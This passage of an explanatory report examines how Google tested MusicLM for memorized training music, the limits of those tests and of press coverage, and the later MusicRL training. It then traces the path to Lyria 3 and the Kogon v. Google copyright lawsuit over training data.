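Fewer than 0.2% of the clips gave an exact match, even with a 10-second prompt. About 1% gave an approximate match. Approximate matches became more common as the prompt got longer, but some appeared with the MuLan tokens alone.

The closest matches were in repetitive passages. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a passage uses many tokens about equally often. The average passage had 4.6 bits of entropy, the same as a passage that uses 24 tokens equally often. Matches with a cost below 0.5 had 1.0 bit, equivalent to two tokens. A model can continue a held chord or a simple loop correctly without having memorized it, so many of these matches may not be meaningful copies. But the 1.0-bit figure excludes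 matches with costs between 0.5 and 0.85, which may be more varied.

The threshold is also likely to flag some passages that aren't copies. The unrelated pairs usually came from different kinds of music, but each generated passage started from the original's MuLan tokens, so it tended to share the original's genre and instruments. Two solo piano pieces will match more closely than a piano piece and a techno track, even if neither copies the other.

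### Limits of the figures and the press reports

The 1% is a share of training clips. If the sample was representative, about 50,000 of the five million clips would give an approximate match under the same conditions. The share of ordinary users' outputs that copy a recording could be higher or lower. Users would be less likely to get back any particular clip, because they type a description instead of supplying the clip's own tokens, and because MusicLM normally draws its tokens at random. But the researchers compared each passage only with the clip it came from, so they would have missed a copy of any other recording. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), who compare six such tests in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, also note that nobody listened to the results as part of MusicLM's test.

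The test also did not cover the finished audio. Agostinelli and colleagues point out that the acoustic stages add variety even when the semantic tokens are identical. But when they generated the sound several times from the same semantic tokens, the echo, distortion and sometimes the instruments changed, while the rhythm and part of the main melody tended to stay, so a listener might still recognize a copied tune. The test did not measure whether the music resembled a singer's voice or an artist's style, and it could miss a melody that the model had moved to another key.

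Press coverage gave many readers a different account. TechCrunch, as quoted in ETCentric's *Google's MusicLM AI Can Generate Tunes from Text Prompts*, reported that about 1% of the music MusicLM generated was "directly replicated from the songs on which it trained". InsideHook likewise wrote that the output was directly copied one percent of the time. Both mistook a share of training clips for a share of generated music, and an approximate match between token counts for a direct copy. In May 2023, Engadget's *Google opens up access to its text-to-music AI* still described copyrighted material as copied directly into MusicLM's songs. The concern about copying was reasonable, but Google's figures don't show how often MusicLM's output directly copied its training data.

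### Later ways of measuring copying

More recent tests check for the same composition even when the sound is different. Kim and colleagues tried several methods on their own model, MixAudio, which generates single-instrument parts from audio prompts. They searched its training data for matches to 994 generated parts. At least one search system flagged 171 of the parts, and three of the researchers listened to those and confirmed 32 as reproductions.

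| Method | Confirmed reproductions found (of 32) | Other parts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA (recognizes versions of a piece) | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS (recognizes versions of a piece) | 22 | 38 |
| Token histograms, as for MusicLM | 1 | 33 |
| Exact token matches, as for Meta's MusicGen | 0 | 4 |

This is a poor result for MusicLM's method, but it doesn't show how many copies Google missed. Kim and colleagues ran the method on codec tokens, which mostly describe the sound, while Google used semantic tokens, which carry more of the melody. The comparison also favors the researchers' own system, musicDNA, because it helped choose the 171 parts. In addition, 31 of the 32 reproductions involved recordings that appeared twice in the researchers' dataset. One copy supplied the prompt and the other was in the training data, so the model may have been following the prompt rather than reproducing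 memorized training data.

In the remaining case, the model reproduced the training part in all eight new attempts when given the original accompaniment as input, and in none of the eight attempts without it.

*Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026) takes the same approach, with a benchmark of 350,654 comparisons in which AI models and audio effects disguise the copied music. Version recognition suits the problem better than token matching because a copied song is often still recognizable in a new arrangement.

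Even a melody-based test can understate the risk of copying. The developers behind *YuE* (2025), an open model that generates songs from lyrics, gave it the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio from training songs. They compared 1,200 results with the originals using a system for recognizing cover songs. The similarity scores were well below those of known covers, and the developers concluded that the model recombines patterns creatively. But *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reports that other researchers got YuE to replicate songs by entering their exact lyrics, and got around the filters of Suno, a commercial music service, by using different words that sound the same. Low overall scores don't rule out copies of individual songs, which a determined user will look for.

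In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court found that two of Suno's models had infringed the copyright in six compositions, partly because the models had memorized them. The judgment is not final. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that few developers measure memorization, and recommend that developers report the amount and how they measured it when they release a model.

Outsiders can run some tests for copying with MiRA, a free tool that combines four similarity measures and needs only the audio. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) describes the tool, which can detect copying when more than 10% of a clip, or three seconds, comes from an existing recording. Developers can also try to prevent copying. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) presents a method that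 steers a model away from memorized material as it generates.

### The decision not to release MusicLM

Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledged a risk of "potential misappropriation of creative content". They also expected MusicLM to reflect the biases of its training data, which raised concerns about cultural appropriation and doubts about using it to make music for cultures underrepresented in that data.

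The researchers called for more work on the risks of music generation and said they had "no plans to release models at this point". TechCrunch suggested that the 1% figure was high enough to discourage a release, but the researchers did not set a threshold for releasing the model.

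## The restricted release of MusicLM and the dispute over training data

On 10 May 2023, less than four months after the MusicLM paper, Google let the public sign up to try the model in AI Test Kitchen, the company's site and app for experimental models.

### What the release allowed

A user typed a description, such as "soulful jazz for a dinner party", and MusicLM made two versions. The user could give a trophy to the better one, which would "help improve the model", according to Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*. Each clip lasted 20 seconds, although the researchers had made pieces of up to five minutes. Li (2023) reported in *Google's AI Test Kitchen adds 'MusicLM' text-to-music creator* that users could download the clips. Google warned that it would refuse "certain queries that mention specific artists or include vocals".

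Yim and Manickavasagam, both product managers at Google, did not explain why the company had changed course. They wrote that Google had been working with musicians such as Dan Deacon and holding workshops to see how the technology could help people create. They reported no new test for copied music. The timing makes competition from other AI companies a plausible motive, but Google did not mention it.

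The restrictions dealt mainly with imitation. Refusing artists' names made it harder to ask for a copy of someone's style, though a user could still describe the style. Refusing vocals reduced the risk of imitating a singer's voice, which was similar to the impersonation risk with AudioLM. Google gave up little by refusing them, because MusicLM's lyrics were nonsense anyway.

The filter that Google described worked on the user's words, so it would not necessarily stop copied melodies, which a model can reproduce even when the user doesn't name the artist. In the memorization test, the model produced some approximate matches from the MuLan tokens alone, and a 20-second clip is long enough to contain a recognizable tune.

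Google had finished training the model before the first person signed up, so restrictions on users could not change how it was trained. Any objection to the use of recordings in training would apply even if the model refused every doubtful prompt.

### What the trophies were for

Google DeepMind used the trophies to train an improved MusicLM. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024), in *MusicRL*, collected 300,000 pairs of clips in which a user had listened to both and chosen a favorite. They gave users no criteria, because they wanted to capture overall taste. (A review of the field, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), mistakenly describes the users as judging quality, coherence and fit with the text.)

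The researchers first trained a reward model, a network that takes a description and a clip's tokens and produces a score, $r$. They fitted the scores to the users' choices with the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 60%. The researchers trained the reward model on 285,000 pairs and tested it on the other 15,000, where it picked the user's favorite 60% of the time. Team members who judged 156 of the pairs did no better, also agreeing with the users in 60% of cases. An earlier study of text summaries had found that people agreed with each other 73 to 77% of the time.

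The next step was reinforcement learning. The model generated music for a description, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made the choices that led to high scores more likely. In simplified form, it maximized

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{original model})$$

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, a model can drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Even with the penalty, the researchers found that training for too long on the users' preferences made the music fit the descriptions less well.

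This step used written descriptions but no further recordings. The descriptions included users' prompts, along with sentences that LaMDA, a Google language model, wrote to describe 150,000 popular songs from their titles and artists.

Cideron and colleagues compared MusicLM with three new versions of it. Experienced listeners rated pairs of clips made from 101 descriptions, with three ratings per pair. The win rates below leave out ties.

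| Version | Trained to improve | Win rate against MusicLM | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Fit with the text and sound quality, scored automatically | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | Users' preferences | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | The automatic scores, then users' preferences | 87% | 3.82 |

Training on the automatic scores alone worked at least as well as training on the trophies alone, but adding the trophies to the scores helped. MusicRL-RU, which used both, beat MusicRL-R, which used only the scores, in 66% of comparisons that had a winner. Users were apparently responding more to the music itself than to its fit with the prompt. They preferred the clip that matched the text better, as measured by MuLan, in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with better sound quality in 53.3%. The reward model was about as accurate without the text, but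 its accuracy fell to 56% when it had only three to five seconds of each clip.

The experiment differed from the trial in two ways that limit what the results show about users. Selected raters judged the new versions, so the win rates don't directly measure whether the public would like them more. The researchers had also changed the model, merging its semantic and coarse acoustic stages and using SoundStorm for the fine tokens, so users had given their trophies to music from a different version.

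The trophies did not help identify copied music. Users chose between two new clips without comparing either to existing recordings, and someone who liked a copied melody could have given that clip a trophy. The trial produced useful data for making MusicLM more appealing, but *MusicRL* does not measure the risk of misappropriation, which Google had given as a concern in January 2023.

### From MusicLM to Lyria 3

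Google later offered another music generator, MusicFX, in AI Test Kitchen. It does not seem to have announced an exact end date for MusicLM. In November 2023 the company introduced the Lyria model, whose output carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that Google's software can detect. The AudioLM detector had to find traces that the model left by accident, whereas a developer adds a watermark on purpose. The watermark can help show that a clip came from Google's model, but not whether the clip copies a song or which recordings Google used in training.

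On 18 February 2026 Google added Lyria 3 to its Gemini app, where it made 30-second tracks with vocals and lyrics from text or images. Google no longer refused to generate vocals. It also no longer refused a prompt because it named an artist, and instead used the name as broad inspiration for the style or mood.

In place of these limits, Google described filters that check the music against existing content. It said that Lyria 3 was "designed for original expression, not for mimicking existing artists", but conceded that its approach "might not be foolproof". Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for musicians suing Google, reports these statements. Checking the output addresses copied melodies more directly than blocking names does, because it can catch a copy whatever the user typed. How much it helps depends on how well the filter recognizes a tune in a new arrangement,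 which is also a difficulty for researchers testing for memorization.

### The evidence on training data

Google has not published a list of the recordings used to train MusicLM or Lyria. Much of the public evidence about how it obtained music comes from the press. In January 2024, Billboard reported that Google had trained on major-label recordings before approaching the labels for deals. Loevy & Loevy write that the report relied on four sources with direct knowledge of the negotiations. The report doesn't name them and concerns major labels, so it is weak evidence about any particular independent musician's work.

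In November 2024, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind and YouTube had built a music tool called Orca, then shelved it after what the article's headline called "a copyright snag". If that is right, Google took the legal risk seriously enough to stop a product. That would not mean Lyria 3 used the same data or raised the same problem.

Google has said that it was "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" in developing Lyria 3. This suggests that agreements covered at least some music, but it doesn't show which recordings they covered or whether they allowed training. It therefore doesn't establish that Google had licensed all the data.

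Google trained another model, Magenta RealTime, on about 190,000 hours of stock music under permissive licenses. Released in June 2025, it produces mainly instrumental music. The plaintiffs argue that Lyria 3's greater abilities, including its realistic vocals, show what Google gained from copyrighted recordings. That inference is weak because the two models could also differ in size, design and purpose. Magenta RealTime does show that Google could train a music generator on a large licensed collection, though perhaps not one that could sing as well as Lyria 3.

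### The case against Google

The musicians filed their lawsuit, *Kogon v. Google*, on 6 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. They include the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon, the Los Angeles composer Magnus Fiennes and members of the Chicago band Directrix. They want to represent other musicians in a class action. All but one had already sued the music generators Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*.

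The plaintiffs allege that Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria 3, without permission or payment. They also allege that it removed identifying information, such as artists' names and track titles, and unlawfully used their voices. They say Lyria 3 competes with them in the markets where they earn their living, such as background music for advertisements, podcasts and games.

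Loevy & Loevy use the history of MusicLM to argue that Google knew of the legal risk. In their account, Google finished the model, withheld it while acknowledging concerns about misappropriation, and released it four months later anyway. It then shelved Orca over copyright concerns and went ahead with Lyria 3. A US court can find direct copyright infringement without proof that the copier knew it was infringing, but knowledge can make the infringement willful and increase the damages.

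Google's January 2023 statement supports only part of this argument. The MusicLM researchers raised misappropriation as a concern because the model might reproduce existing music, and they tested for such copying. They did not say that training on recordings required permission, or that they lacked it. Their warning is better evidence that Google foresaw copied output than that it believed the training was unlawful.

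The plaintiffs also cite Google's research papers for the scale of the copying, but their opening paragraph runs two datasets together, as "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". Many readers would take this as the size of one collection. The figures belong to different models:

| Model | Number of clips | Total length | Use of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan (2022) | 44 million, of 30 seconds each | About 370,000 hours | Learning which music fits which text |
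| MusicLM (2023) | 5 million, averaging 3.4 minutes | 280,000 hours | Learning to generate music |

Loevy & Loevy separate the figures correctly three pages later, but the mix-up still spread. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) said the plaintiffs claimed that Lyria 3 had used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours "of the artists' music". Neither figure measures the plaintiffs' music or Lyria 3's training data, the size of which Google has not made public. The hours also cannot simply be added together, because the same recordings may appear in both datasets.

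### Google's reply

On 8 June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would prevent the musicians from bringing the same claims again. Google (2026) called the idea that it had trained on their works an "unsupported hypothesis" and argued that the only basis for it was that the music had been on YouTube while the company was developing Lyria. It also argued that the musicians had not identified any output that copied their work, or any listener who had mistaken Lyria's music for theirs.

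The trade publication Complete Music Update objected that musicians can only guess what is in Google's training data because the company doesn't disclose it. This is a fair criticism, but Google's secrecy doesn't prove that any particular song was in the data. At this stage the plaintiffs only have to allege facts that make their case plausible. If the case continues, they can ask for Google's internal records.

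Google's main argument is that even if it had used the plaintiffs' music, it had a license to do so. It says each plaintiff accepted YouTube's terms of service when uploading songs, and so gave YouTube and its "Affiliates" a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license". The license includes the right to "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works". The affiliates are the other companies in YouTube's parent group, Alphabet, including Google. Google cites a New York case in which the court dismissed copyright claims against YouTube based on the same wording.

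The dispute is over what that permission covers. Read literally, a license to reproduce a recording and use it in an affiliate's business could allow training a music generator. Many musicians would have understood the license as permission to run a video site, since some accepted versions of the terms from 2008 and 2012, long before Google had a music generator. Google replies that the older versions were just as broad and also bound users to later changes.

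The license argument also depends on where Google got the music. Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026) summarizes the accusation as copying from YouTube "and across the internet". YouTube's terms would not by themselves license a copy taken from another site. The plaintiffs also allege that Google trained on files from Content ID, the system that rights holders use to find their music on YouTube. Complete Music Update explains that many independent artists use Content ID through a distributor with its own contract, and upload videos to YouTube separately under the general terms. The same song could therefore be on Google's servers under two different agreements.

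In the motion, Google relied on the license rather than on fair use, the argument that US law allows training without permission. If the court accepts that the license covers training, Google would not need separate agreements to train on music that independent artists upload directly. The effect on major labels could be smaller because they negotiate their own contracts with YouTube, which Complete Music Update presumes don't give Google such wide rights.

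The motion also challenges particular claims:

- **Registration.** Google argues that Mell, an Atlanta producer, and the members of Directrix can't sue over works whose copyright they had not registered when the case began.
- **Identifying information.** Google argues that the plaintiffs don't specify what information it removed from which recordings. It adds that the training data, as they describe it, consists of tokens rather than identical copies. The plaintiffs counter in advance that such tokens can be turned back into sound, as SoundStream's can. Google makes this argument about the removal of identifying information, so it doesn't settle whether making the tokens infringed copyright.
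- **Voices.** The plaintiffs claim that Google must have extracted "voiceprints", measurements that identify a person by voice. Google answers that they point to no step in its training that did this. It accepts that the YouTube license doesn't supply the separate written consent that Illinois law requires for voiceprints, but argues that federal copyright law overrides the claim.

In July Google filed a further brief rejecting the plaintiffs' narrower reading of the license, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026). On 29 August ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case under Judge Sunil Harjani without an outcome. He does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.
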